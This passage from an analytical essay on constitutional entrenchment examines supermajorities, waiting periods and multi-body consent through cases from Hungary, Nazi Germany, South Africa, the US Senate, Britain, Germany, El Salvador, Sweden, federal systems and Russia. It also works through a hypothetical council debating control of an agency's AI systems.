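The legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi traces the Hungarian Constitutional Court's review of constitutional changes in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). In 2012 the court annulled parts of a set of "transitional provisions" that parliament had adopted separately and declared to be part of the constitution. The judges did not accept parliament's declaration as decisive. Fidesz then used its two-thirds majority to write many of the same provisions into the constitution itself, the Fundamental Law. The same amendment limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure for constitutional changes.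 In 2013 a majority of the judges accepted this limit in the case that challenged it.

In 2026 the court's majority applied the same restriction to Tisza's amendments. Several judges criticised the changes but agreed that they had no power to review them. Polt, whose term had been ended by the seventeenth amendment, dissented and relied on the court's 2012 reasoning against Fidesz. Drinóczi calls this a "positional reversal" because judges were now using an argument against Fidesz's abuse of its majority to protect the order Fidesz had built.

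Fidesz weakened the court while it had the votes to amend the constitution, so it had no effective court to appeal to when it lost those votes. A party that expected to lose power might have kept the court strong for its own protection, but Fidesz seems to have expected any successor to win less than a two-thirds majority.

### Tisza's plan for its own two thirds

Márton Melléthei-Barna, Tisza's leading member on legal affairs, told reporters that the party would introduce a more proportional electoral system to make it less likely that any one party wins a two-thirds majority. He expected to finish within two years, according to Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?*. Bakó had recommended this reform in May. She argued that under a proportional system even ordinary legislation would usually require a coalition, so most cardinal laws would be unnecessary.

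She would keep stronger protection for a few subjects, but parliament would not always control it. Voters would have to approve changes to electoral law in a referendum, and local governments would have to consent to moves that centralised power. The constitution currently excludes electoral law from referendums, so parliament would have to amend the constitution first.

The government has also started work on a new constitution. In late October 2026 a delegation from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, visited Hungary to discuss the seventeenth amendment and the plans for the new constitution (Infostart, *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság*, 2026). In December the government published a bill on the drafting process and invited comments until 15 January. The bill would create an advisory body of forty. The governing party would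 nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, and parties outside parliament four, and civil organisations, legal institutions and academics would choose the other twenty (444.hu, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, 2026). Magyar expects the work to take about a year and to include a referendum.

None of this is binding yet. Tisza could still adopt a constitution with its own votes, as Fidesz did in 2011. Until it changes the electoral law, it could also keep winning two thirds of the seats with about half the votes, as Fidesz did.

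### Removing opponents: Germany in 1933

After the election of March 1933, Hitler's Nazis held 288 of the 647 seats in the German parliament, the Reichstag, and their nationalist allies held 52. Together they had 340 seats, less than two thirds. The coalition proposed an Enabling Act that would let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution, so the act had to pass as a constitutional amendment. That required two thirds of the members, or 432, to attend, and two thirds of those attending to vote for it.

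If every deputy had attended, the coalition would have needed 92 votes from other parties. But police had arrested many of the 81 Communist deputies, and the rest had fled or gone into hiding, so none attended on 23 March. Twenty-six Social Democrats were also absent, many of them under arrest or in exile, as were two deputies from other parties. That left 538 deputies present, so a two-thirds majority required 359 votes, and the coalition needed only 19 from other parties.

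The opposition might still have prevented a vote by staying away. If the remaining 94 Social Democrats and thirteen other deputies had done so, attendance would have fallen below 432. The government's supporters prevented this by first changing the Reichstag's rules of procedure, which took only an ordinary majority, so that deputies absent without an accepted excuse counted as present.

The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. Since 444 is more than two thirds of all 647 deputies, the act would have passed even if the 109 absent deputies had attended and opposed it, assuming everyone else voted the same way. That is a large assumption, because armed stormtroopers filled the building, and the Catholic Centre Party, which supplied 72 of the votes, had seen what happened to the Communists. Hitler had also promised the party's leaders that he would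 respect the rights of the churches. The arrests lowered the number of votes he needed and probably made the remaining deputies more willing to vote for the act. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party in Germany.

A government can raise its share of the votes by removing opponents or adding supporters, and removal takes fewer people. Suppose the council of ninety required two thirds of its members rather than a fixed sixty votes, and the faction had grown to fifty, ten short of the threshold. If it expelled fifteen opponents, its fifty members would make up two thirds of the remaining seventy-five. If it appointed new members instead, it would need thirty, which would give it eighty out of 120. In general, a faction *d* votes short of two thirds must remove 1.5*d* opponents or add 3*d* supporters.

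A fixed requirement of sixty votes would make expelling opponents useless, because the faction would still have only fifty votes. But it would make packing easier, since ten new members would be enough.

### Adding supporters: South Africa, 1951–57

South Africa's National Party won power in 1948 and wanted to take voters officially classed as Coloured, meaning of mixed descent, off the common electoral roll in the Cape. The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute that served as the country's constitution, protected their place on it. Removing them required the votes of two thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, and changing that requirement took the same majority.

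In 1951 the government ignored this requirement. Each house, sitting separately, passed a bill by ordinary majority to move these voters to a separate roll, where they would elect four white members. The government argued that South Africa's parliament had become sovereign in 1931 and that the old British procedure no longer bound it. In March 1952 the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, unanimously held the act invalid. As in *Trethowan*, the judges ruled that parliament could make the change only by the required procedure.

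Parliament responded with another act that made its own members a "High Court of Parliament", which could overrule the judges by a simple majority. The Appellate Division struck this down later in 1952 because the new court was parliament under another name. The government then sought the required two-thirds majority in joint sittings in 1953 and 1954, but fell short.

The government succeeded by changing the court and the Senate, both of which the 1909 act had left to ordinary legislation. In 1955 parliament required eleven judges to hear constitutional cases, and the government appointed new judges to make up the number. Parliament also enlarged the Senate from 48 seats to 89 and changed how senators were chosen, which gave the National Party 77 of the seats. In 1956 a joint sitting passed the measure with the necessary two-thirds majority. The enlarged court upheld it the next year by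 ten votes to one. Oliver Schreiner, the dissenting judge, thought that a Senate designed only to produce the required majority was not the kind of Senate the constitution's drafters had in mind.

The entrenched clause protected the threshold and itself, but an ordinary majority could change the size of the Senate and the court. Still, the clause kept Coloured voters in the Cape on the common roll for the 1953 election, and the government needed five years to remove them. To prevent this manoeuvre, the drafters would have had to protect the Senate's composition, and probably the court's, as strongly as the right to vote.

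### Overruling the chair: the United States Senate

In the United States Senate, a minority can block a measure by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. The written rules require three fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, to end debate on most matters, and two thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. A party with 52 seats therefore cannot rewrite the three-fifths rule if the other party resists, so majorities have reinterpreted it instead.

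On 21 November 2013 the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, claimed that ending debate on most nominations took only a simple majority. The presiding officer rejected this, because the rule plainly required sixty votes. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which decides such appeals by simple majority, and 52 senators voted to overrule the chair. Their vote set a binding precedent without changing the text of the rule. Later majorities used the same method.

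| Date | What the majority changed | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2013 | A simple majority can end debate on nominations, except to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| 6 April 2017 | The same applies to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| 3 April 2019 | Remaining debate on many lower-level nominees falls from thirty hours to two | 51–48 |
| 11 September 2025 | The Senate can consider many executive nominees together | 53–45 |

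Democrats made the first of these changes and Republicans the other three. In 2013 the Democrats kept the sixty-vote requirement for Supreme Court nominations, but they had shown how to remove it too. Republicans used the same method in 2017, when they could not get sixty votes to advance Neil Gorsuch's nomination.

On paper, the two-thirds requirement for ending debate on rule changes is stronger than double entrenchment requires, but it applies only when someone proposes a rule change. A majority can avoid it by calling its decision an interpretation of the existing rules.

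Such a majority must still want to act. In January 2022, Democratic leaders tried to use a similar appeal to pass a voting-rights bill without sixty votes, but two Democratic senators joined the Republicans and the attempt failed 52 to 48.

### A second statute: Britain in 2019

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 took away the British prime minister's power to choose the date of an election. It set elections five years apart and allowed an early one if two thirds of all members of the House of Commons (434 of 650) voted for it, or if the government lost a vote of confidence and no government won the house's confidence within fourteen days.

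In April 2017 the main opposition party also wanted an election, and Theresa May's motion met the threshold easily, passing by 522 votes to 13. Boris Johnson's third motion for an early election, on 28 October 2019, won by 299 votes to 70 but failed. The act measured the threshold against all seats rather than votes cast, so opposition members could defeat him by abstaining.

The next day his government introduced a short bill that set the election for 12 December. The 2011 act was an ordinary statute, and nothing in it protected its threshold from a later statute. A simple majority was therefore enough, and the bill passed the Commons by 438 votes to 20.

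Those 438 votes were four more than the original rule required. The opposition Labour Party had changed its position after the European Union agreed to postpone Britain's departure, so a fourth motion might have passed as well. But by choosing a bill, the government no longer needed two thirds. Johnson could not use this route in September because he lacked a reliable majority even for ordinary legislation. The two-thirds rule therefore restrained him only while he lacked a simple majority for an election. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

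### The rule Germany left in statute

In December 2024 German politicians, with Hungary and Poland in mind, tried to protect their Federal Constitutional Court before anyone attacked it. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, already established the court, and it also puts a few principles beyond any amendment. But many of the rules that kept the court independent were only in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could have added seats and filled them with allies, or changed how long the judges served.

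The Bundestag, the lower house, voted 600 to 69 to move the most important of these details into the Basic Law, and the upper house, the Bundesrat, agreed. The constitution now fixes the number of judges at sixteen, divides them into two chambers, and gives each a single twelve-year term with retirement at 68. Changing any of this requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. The amendment therefore protects against the method South Africa's government used on its Senate and highest court.

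The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half the judges by a two-thirds majority, so the main parties have to agree on candidates their rivals can accept. The drafters left out the two-thirds requirement, though it looks at least as important as the rules they included. It remains in the statute, where a simple majority can change it.

German lawmakers left the two-thirds rule for electing constitutional judges in an ordinary statute because, if it were in the Basic Law, repealing it would also take two thirds. Any group with more than a third of the seats could then block both the election of new judges and the repeal of the rule. Retiring judges would not be replaced, and the other parties would have no lawful way to break the deadlock. While the rule stays in the statute, an ordinary majority can lower the threshold if a minority refuses every candidate, but a majority acting in bad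 faith can lower it too.

This was a realistic concern. In the Bundestag elected in February 2025, the far-right AfD held 152 of the 630 seats and the Left 64. Together they had 216, enough to block a two-thirds vote, although they agree on very little. In July 2025 the governing parties cancelled a vote on three judges because one candidate had lost support among their own members. The Bundestag did not fill the judgeships until September.

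Under the 2024 reform, if one house fails to elect a judge within a set time, the law can let the other house fill the place. Since both houses require two thirds, this helps only if the blocking minority is weaker in the other house. Hungarian reformers have also faced the problem of deadlock. Fazekas and colleagues want the opposition to have a real say in choosing constitutional judges, with safeguards to stop it from stalling the process. Bakó suggests raising the threshold to four fifths if the electoral system stays as it is, but only under rules that give the opposition no reason to boycott appointments.

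The protections that Germany moved into its constitution also limit the harm from leaving out the threshold for electing judges. If a single party won a majority in the Bundestag and lowered that threshold, it still could not add seats or shorten terms, and the Bundestag fills only eight of the sixteen seats. Judges serve twelve-year terms, so about three of those eight seats fall vacant in a four-year parliament, or somewhat more if judges reach the retirement age of 68 first. The party would probably have to win several elections before it had chosen most of the court.

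## Do waiting periods and repeated votes protect a limit?

The long terms of Germany's constitutional judges would slow down a hostile party. Many constitutions slow down amendments in a similar way, by requiring a waiting period or more than one vote, however large the initial majority.

### What a delay can do

A delay gives opponents time to learn of a proposal, persuade others and go to court. It can also outlast a majority that formed in a moment of panic. The Swedish government made a similar case for Sweden's slow procedure in 2025, according to *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, a report by the Swedish parliament's constitution committee (Konstitutionsutskottet). The government argued that the procedure prevents rash decisions, allows a public debate around an election, and gives some assurance that the system of government changes only if a stable majority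 of voters accepts the change.

The simplest delay is a fixed waiting period. Suppose the council of ninety had to wait six months between announcing a change to its rules and voting on it. The forty-six members who want the director to have sole command of the AI systems would lose the advantage of surprise. But they would still have forty-six votes after the wait, unless somebody changed their mind.

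Requiring two votes with an election in between can change who casts the second vote. If a faction has probability *p* of keeping the seats it needs at each election, and elections are independent, its chance of keeping them through *n* elections is *p*ⁿ. A faction with an even chance at each election has a 25 per cent chance of keeping those seats through two elections, while one with a 95 per cent chance at each has an 86 per cent chance of keeping them through three. But elections are often not independent, because the winner of the first can rewrite the electoral law before the second, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

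A waiting period can also lengthen with each objection. The council might make every change wait one month, plus another month for each member who objects. A correction that nobody minds would take effect after a month, but the faction's change, with forty-four objectors, would wait forty-five months. However, a faction that holds nearly every seat would face few objectors and therefore a short wait.

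### El Salvador's two legislatures

Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution used to require one Legislative Assembly to approve an amendment by half its members plus one, and the next to ratify it by two thirds. The same procedure applied to changing Article 248 itself (double entrenchment), so nobody could lawfully abolish the delay without going through it once.

New Ideas, the party of El Salvador's President Nayib Bukele, went through this amendment procedure once. The outgoing Assembly voted to change Article 248 in its last session, and the new Assembly ratified the change nine months later.

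| Date | Decision | Votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The outgoing Assembly approves a change to Article 248 | 66 in favour | 43 of 84 |
| 29 January 2025 | The new Assembly ratifies it | 57–3 | 40 of 60 |
| 31 July 2025 | The same Assembly approves and ratifies the removal of presidential term limits | 57–3 | 31, then 45, of 60 |

The change kept the old route and added a faster one. According to a later decree that restates the rule (Asamblea Legislativa, 2026), the next Assembly can still ratify an amendment by two thirds, but the Assembly that approved it can now ratify it too, by three quarters. Ana Figueroa, a deputy who presented the reform, said that it took nothing away from the article and added "one more lock" (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency*, 2024). This was misleading,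 because adding a second way to amend a constitution can't make amendment harder.

Figueroa also said that 14 reforms to the 1983 constitution had been ratified and 39 had not. She took this as a sign that the constitution needed periodic review. But if all 39 had passed a first vote, then later Assemblies had declined to ratify about three quarters of the reforms their predecessors approved, and the second vote had been a serious obstacle for four decades.

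El Salvador's requirement for a second vote by a new legislature was no obstacle in January 2025 because the same party had won both legislatures. According to Latin America Reports' *El Salvador scraps presidential term limits* (2025), New Ideas held 54 of the 60 seats in the new Assembly, so it could have met even a 90 per cent threshold without its allies.

Voters also had no chance to react to the proposal between the two votes, because they had already elected the new Assembly when the old one approved the change. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas reforms Constitution despite timeline prohibitions* (2024) reports that the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court had ruled in two earlier cases that a proposed amendment must be put to voters in a legislative election, and that an Assembly may not approve one after the results are final. Article 248 itself mentioned only the next Assembly,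 so New Ideas obeyed the delay as written but not as the court had interpreted it. In El Salvador Now's *The Constitution will become a mere law* (2025), the constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya said the ratification violated the constitution in both form and substance.

The court was unlikely to enforce its earlier rulings. In May 2021 the Assembly, newly controlled by New Ideas, had dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. Later that year the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had long been understood to forbid. He won in February 2024 with 85 per cent of the vote, according to bne IntelliNews' *El Salvador removes presidential term limits as Bukele tightens grip on power* (2025). The party had therefore already avoided the term limit once through reinterpretation before it removed the limit by amendment.

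### One evening in July

On 31 July 2025 the Assembly used its new route to approve the amendments and ratify them a few hours later. The deputies waived the usual procedure and held no legislative study, according to Confidencial's *El Salvador Approves Indefinite Presidential Re-Election, Backed by Bukele-Controlled Legislature* (2025). El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) describes how the party used certificates from the official gazette to approve and ratify the amendments on the same day.

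Besides removing term limits, the amendments lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of presidential elections. According to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025), they also cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, so that presidential, legislative and municipal elections would all take place in 2027.

Under the old rule, the amendments would have had to wait for the Assembly elected in 2027. New Ideas might well have won two thirds of its seats too. But opponents would have had more than a year, including an election campaign, to argue about term limits.

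Opponents had nine months to argue about the change to Article 248, and they did. On the day of the first vote, the opposition deputy Claudia Ortiz urged Salvadorans "to be aware of what might happen", according to El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly changes how Constitution can be amended* (2024). After the ratification, Amnesty International warned in *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) that it drastically reduced the space for debate. But the proposal concerned only the amendment procedure, so opponents could guess which limits the party would use it to remove, but had no text to campaign against until July.

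An earlier attempt to change the same article had failed. In 1991, during the negotiations that ended the country's civil war, business, academic and professional groups objected that the change would give constitution-making power to an Assembly that had no mandate for it. Augusto López, an academic who has studied the episode, says in El Salvador Now's *The ruling party prepares to remain in power after reform* (2025) that their resistance stopped it. Objections can therefore stop a change without an election if its proposers need the objectors' cooperation. A party with 54 of 60 seats and a president who had won 85 per cent of the vote needed much less cooperation.

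### Sweden's intervening election

In Sweden, the Riksdag must pass an amendment twice in identical wording, and the second vote can take place only after a general election, once the new members have met. New Ideas' timing would not work there, because if the first vote came after polling day, the second would have to wait for the following election. Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, notes that the new Riksdag must accept or reject the whole package without editing it.

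Under Sweden's existing rules, both votes on a constitutional amendment need only a majority of those voting. A coalition with a narrow majority could therefore rewrite the whole constitution if it won two elections in a row. In practice, parties have sought much broader support. Ruotsi, a constitutional lawyer at Uppsala University, reports that they have historically not pursued amendments that either the Social Democrats or the Moderates, long the two largest parties, opposed.

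In 2020 the government asked an all-party committee to consider whether the formal rules were strong enough. The committee proposed stricter rules in 2023, without dissent from any party, and the government largely followed its advice.

| | Old rule | Rule from 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal first reaches the chamber | At least nine months before the election | At least ten months before the election |
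| First vote | More than half of those voting, with no deadline before the election | At least half of all 349 members, at least four months before the election |
| Second vote, after the election | More than half of those voting | Two thirds of all members, or 233 |

By the time the Riksdag considered the bill, the far-right Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party, had turned against the new amendment procedure. They argued that a fairly small minority could block urgent or technical changes, and they wanted the two-thirds rule to cover only the provisions most important to democracy. The government replied that those provisions were hard to identify and that the fundamental laws should have equal standing.

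The Sweden Democrats had a point, since 117 members could now block a correction to an outdated clause. But if the rules exempted technical changes, a majority that wanted to weaken a limit would have a reason to call its amendment technical. The United States Senate's treatment of the filibuster shows how easily a majority can decide such questions in its own favour.

The Riksdag passed the bill for the first time on 1 October 2025. Swedish law lets a minority of members call a referendum on a pending amendment, to be held on election day. A tenth of the members must request it, and a third must then vote for it. Thirty-eight Sweden Democrats requested one, but only 70 members voted for it, short of the 117 needed, and 257 voted against (Riksdag, 2025).

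Voters elected a new Riksdag in September 2026. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's centre-right coalition, which had introduced the bill, failed to win a majority, and left-wing opposition leader Magdalena Andersson got the chance to form a government, according to iDNES.cz's *Švédsko změnilo ústavu, zbaví občanství cizince, kteří spáchali zločin*. The new Riksdag passed the bill again on 4 November, by 284 votes to 61 according to Teige's *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (2026). The official record, Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), lists 61 votes against from the Sweden Democrats, so no other party voted against it.

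The reform received 284 votes, 51 more than the new rule requires, so the reform's supporters met the standard they set for later parliaments. The new rule covers every constitutional amendment, including any attempt to repeal the rule, so it is doubly entrenched.

No government has yet tried to get around the new rule. Sweden's record also doesn't show that the old delay could restrain a determined majority, because the parties usually sought broad agreement and so it rarely had to. The reform does show that an amendment can survive a real change in the balance of power if enough parties support it. The Social Democrats, the largest party in the new Riksdag, cast 99 votes for the reform. No party comes close to two thirds, so future amendments will need the support of several parties.

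### How long is long enough?

When a second vote must wait for an election, the length of the delay depends on when the first vote takes place. Another amendment that the Riksdag confirmed on 4 November 2026 makes it harder to dismiss the parliamentary ombudsmen, who oversee public authorities. Its first vote was in June 2023, according to Karpmyr (2026), in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*, so it waited well over three years. A week later the Riksdag confirmed a package that protects abortion, allows the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and permits new restrictions on criminal associations. The first vote on that package was on 20 May 2026, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). That was less than four months before the election, and the package waited less than six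 months in total.

Under the rules that apply from April 2027, a first vote on that date would normally be too late. The government wanted a deadline because the Riksdag can alter a proposal before the first vote, and voters need time to study the final text and see which parties supported it. Konstitutionsutskottet noted that the Riksdag had usually voted well before elections, but that no rule required it to.

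### Who can shorten the wait?

A strict delay also holds up urgent corrections, so drafters often provide exceptions. Sweden's constitution committee can waive the ten-month and four-month deadlines if five sixths of its members agree. On a committee of seventeen, that requires fifteen votes, so any three members can block a waiver. An amendment that misses the deadlines must then wait for another election. Even when the committee grants a waiver, it can only shorten the notice that voters get, not remove the required election.

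El Salvador's new rule lets the Assembly pass an amendment without an intervening election, but only if at least three quarters of its members agree. Any sixteen of the sixty members could therefore delay an amendment until the next Assembly. The council's delay also depends on the number of objectors, lengthening as more members object, and the Salvadoran case shows how such a delay can fail. The opposition had three votes, so under the council's formula of one month plus one for each objector, Bukele's party would have waited four months.

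Sweden allows something similar for the main provisions of its Riksdag Act, which regulates parliament's work and ranks between the constitution and ordinary law. Three quarters of the members can change those provisions in a single vote. Sweden confined this shortcut to parliamentary procedure, while El Salvador applied the same threshold to its constitution.

The council of ninety would face the same choice about exceptions. AI systems might draft and carry out a change within minutes, so even a short wait could give opponents useful time. Software might help enforce the wait. But if forty-six members could declare an emergency and vote at once, the faction would waive the wait on the day it proposed the repeal. If a waiver took seventy-five votes, any sixteen members could block it. The faction's forty-four opponents would then have their six months, though they would still need to win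 over at least one of the forty-six or replace one at an election.

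## Does it help to require the consent of several separate bodies?

A waiting period leaves the decision with the same council, so the faction still wins if it keeps its forty-six seats. Drafters can instead require *cross-layer approval*, in which separate bodies, often at different levels of government, must each agree to a change. Repealing the limit on the agency's director might take a vote of the council, votes in most of the country's regional assemblies, and the agreement of an independent audit board. A faction that captured only the council would have one of the three consents it needed.

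### Three federal designs

Article V of the United States Constitution divides the power to amend it between Congress and the states. Two thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. (State legislatures can also ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but none has ever met.) Any thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population.

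In Australia, voters must approve any change to the constitution. Under section 128, after parliament passes a bill, the change needs a majority of all voters and a majority in at least four of the six states at a referendum. If one house of parliament refuses the bill twice, the other can still have it put to the voters. If a change would alter a state's boundaries or cut its share of seats, a majority of voters in that state must also approve it.

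Canada has different constitutional amendment procedures for different subjects. The general one requires the consent of both federal houses and at least seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the country's population between them. Section 41 of the Constitution Act, 1982 requires the consent of every province for a short list of subjects, including the monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court and the amendment procedure itself. The unanimity rule is therefore doubly entrenched, meaning that it can be changed only with every province's consent.

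In 1974 Australians rejected a proposal to let a constitutional amendment pass with three states in favour instead of four. Three years later, a proposal to hold elections for both houses on the same day won 62 per cent of the national vote but failed because it carried only three states. It would have passed under the rule rejected in 1974.

### How often amendments pass

Members of Congress had introduced nearly 12,000 amendments to the U.S. Constitution by late January 2025, according to the National Constitution Center's *Newly proposed constitutional amendments face steep challenges*. Congress sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27. The other six concerned the size of the House of Representatives, foreign titles of nobility, slavery, child labour, equal rights for women, and representation for the District of Columbia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals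 to Amend the U.S. Constitution* (2024).

The states approved more than four fifths of the amendments that reached them, and Congress stopped almost everything else. The states still matter, because Congress has little reason to send them an amendment they are likely to reject. The overall success rate of about 0.2 per cent is a poor measure of how hard the procedure is, since many proposals repeat earlier ones or are gestures their sponsors never expected to pass.

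Australian voters approved eight of the 45 constitutional amendments put to them between 1906 and 2023. Of the 37 that failed, 32 lost the national vote. The other five won nationally but failed because they did not carry a majority of states.

Canada's unanimity rule has stopped more ambitious plans. In 1987 Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and all ten provincial premiers agreed on the Meech Lake Accord, which would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society. Parts of it needed unanimity, and the legislatures had three years to approve it. In that time three provinces changed governments, and Newfoundland's new government withdrew the approval its predecessor had given. In Manitoba Elijah Harper, an Indigenous member of the legislature, refused the consent needed to bring the accord to a vote in time, because it did nothing for Indigenous peoples. The accord lapsed in June 1990 because these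 two provinces, with about 6 per cent of Canada's population, had not approved it.

In 1992 the federal government and all ten premiers agreed on a broader package, the Charlottetown Accord, and put it to the voters, though the constitution did not require a referendum. About 54 per cent voted against it. Canada made thirteen amendments between 1983 and 2022: eight with the consent of the one province concerned, four through the federal parliament alone, and only one under the seven-province procedure. None used the procedure that requires unanimity.

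Section 41 has also worked as its drafters intended. In 2013 the federal government appointed Marc Nadon, a federal judge, to one of the three Supreme Court seats reserved for Quebec, and parliament passed a law declaring him eligible. In 2014 the court held, by six votes to one, that he was not eligible. It also held that parliament could not change the eligibility rules for those seats alone, because the rules are part of the court's composition, which can be changed only with every province's consent. By contrast, South Africa's government needed only an ordinary majority to enlarge its highest court in 1955.

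### Independent and shared capture

Suppose changing a limit requires the consent of three bodies, each with a 30 per cent chance of capture. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three are captured is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, about one-eleventh of the risk with a single body.

But a single event can lead to the capture of several bodies at once. A popular leader's party might win every election in the same year, or one ministry might control all the budgets. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one faction captures all three bodies at once, and that otherwise each has an independent 12.5 per cent chance of being captured. Each body still has a 30 per cent chance of capture, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all three are captured is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent.

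| Bodies that must consent | All captured, if independent | All captured, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

In general, if the shared event has probability *q* and each body otherwise falls with probability *r*, then *n* bodies all fall with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*ⁿ. Adding bodies shrinks the second term but does not reduce *q*. Someone who looked at each body separately could not tell the two cases apart, because each body's risk is 30 per cent in both.

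An extra approver helps most if whatever captures the other approvers is unlikely to capture it too. The approver doesn't have to be a legislature. US state attorneys general, for example, have a say over some changes at OpenAI, and some engineers want several parties to sign any update to the rules built into AI chips.

The calculation also assumes that the faction must hold all the bodies at the same time. If consents never expire, the faction can collect them one by one. In 1789 Congress sent the states an amendment that delays any change in its members' pay until after an election. The amendment had no deadline, and it became the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, when approvals given over two centuries reached three quarters of the states. If a faction has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each of three bodies in any one term, then over five terms it has about a 13 per cent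 chance of holding all three at once, but about a 58 per cent chance of holding each at least once.

Deadlines close this gap, as Canada's three-year limit did for Meech Lake, but someone has to control them. Congress gave the states seven years to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment of 1972. In 1978 it added more than three years by simple majority, although proposing the amendment had required a two-thirds majority. A federal court in Idaho ruled in 1981 that Congress had no power to extend the deadline. The extension expired with too few states in favour before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

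### Russia's five approvals

Russia's procedure for most constitutional amendments is "almost identical to Article V", according to *Farewell to the European Constitutional Tradition* (Socher, 2020). An amendment needs the support of two thirds of the State Duma, the lower house, and three quarters of the Federation Council, the upper house. Two thirds of the regional legislatures must then approve it, and *2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia* (Belov) adds that a simple majority is enough in each. For years after the constitution was adopted in 1993, people thought amending it was politically unfeasible, and the first amendment came only in 2008.

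By then the bodies that had to consent were much less independent. The constitution lets ordinary legislation determine how the Federation Council is formed. In 2000 President Vladimir Putin used this to replace its members, who had been regional governors and speakers, with appointed representatives. A few years later he ended direct elections for governors, which did not return until 2012. Russian law also bans regional parties, so local politicians need a national party, and the Kremlin has great influence over those.

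On 15 January 2020 Putin proposed a set of amendments to Russia's constitution. On 10 March, during the Duma's second reading, a deputy suggested not counting the terms Putin had already served. Five bodies approved the final text, which limits a president to two terms but does not count earlier ones, so Putin can stay until 2036.

| Body | Date in 2020 | Approval required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
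| State Duma | 11 March | Two thirds of deputies | 383 for, none against, 43 abstaining |
| Federation Council | 11 March | Three quarters of members | 160 for, 1 against, 3 abstaining |
| Regional legislatures | 12–13 March | 57 of 85 | All 85 in favour |
| Constitutional Court | 16 March | Added for this occasion | In favour |
| Voters | 25 June–1 July | Added for this occasion; more than half of those voting | 77.92% in favour |

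Russia's 2020 constitutional amendments won the approval of both houses of parliament and more than two thirds of the regions in roughly 24 hours, according to Meduza's *Russia's constitutional amendments speed through regional legislatures* (2020). By the next day, all 85 regional assemblies, including two in annexed Crimea, had agreed. In Canada, by contrast, the prime minister and every premier supported the Meech Lake and Charlottetown accords but could not get them adopted.

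Independent assemblies might all approve a popular measure, so unanimity alone does not prove common control. But the amendments were not especially popular at the time. Socher cites surveys by the Levada Center, an independent pollster. In February, about two thirds of respondents had no clear opinion on what the amendments were about, and in March supporters led by only six points. If each assembly had decided independently, with a 90 per cent chance of approving, the chance of all 85 approving would have been about 1 in 8,000.

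Dissent within the assemblies was also rare. Yabloko, a liberal opposition party, claimed in its press release *The irremovability of power will lead to the collapse of the country* (2020) that only its own deputies had voted against the amendments in Karelia, Pskov and Khabarovsk. Khabarovsk is the strongest example because a rival party controlled it. The Liberal Democrats, a nationalist party that usually supported the Kremlin on national questions, had won the governorship from Putin's party in 2018 and most of the assembly in 2019. A ruler can therefore control a second body through a rival party's leadership as well as through his own party's seats.

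The amending law itself added the court review and the popular vote. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2014 that it had no power to review amendments, as Belov points out, but it approved these over a weekend. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, which combined the new term rule with guarantees on pensions. Interfax's *CEC confirms results of vote on constitutional amendments* (2020) gives the official result, which critics have disputed on statistical grounds.

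The court and the voters probably could not have stopped Russia's amendments. In *Examining the legitimacy and legality of the ad hominem term-limit waiver*, a memorandum for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Omtzigt (2023) reports the Venice Commission's view that the amendments had to enter into force once parliament and the regions had agreed, whatever the court or the voters decided. Russian officials still cited the approval of parliament, every region and the people when they defended the change. The extra steps therefore gave officials more approval to cite, even though opponents gained no additional veto.

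Russia's constitution also has a stricter procedure for changing its basic principles, its bill of rights and the chapter on amendment. Such changes require a Constitutional Assembly, and by 2020 parliament had never passed the law needed to convene one. Socher observes that the drafters of the 2020 amendments put all their changes in other chapters, evidently to avoid this procedure. The Venice Commission thought the subjects of the amendments still called for an assembly. But the procedure depended on which chapters were amended, and that was up to the drafters.

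### When a veto blocks a repair

Each extra consent makes both good and bad changes harder to pass. If each of three bodies independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving a useful repair, it passes about half the time. With ten bodies, the figure falls to 11 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because bodies that judge a repair on its merits will often agree. Ideally, the approvers would owe their jobs to different people and agree because they see the same evidence.

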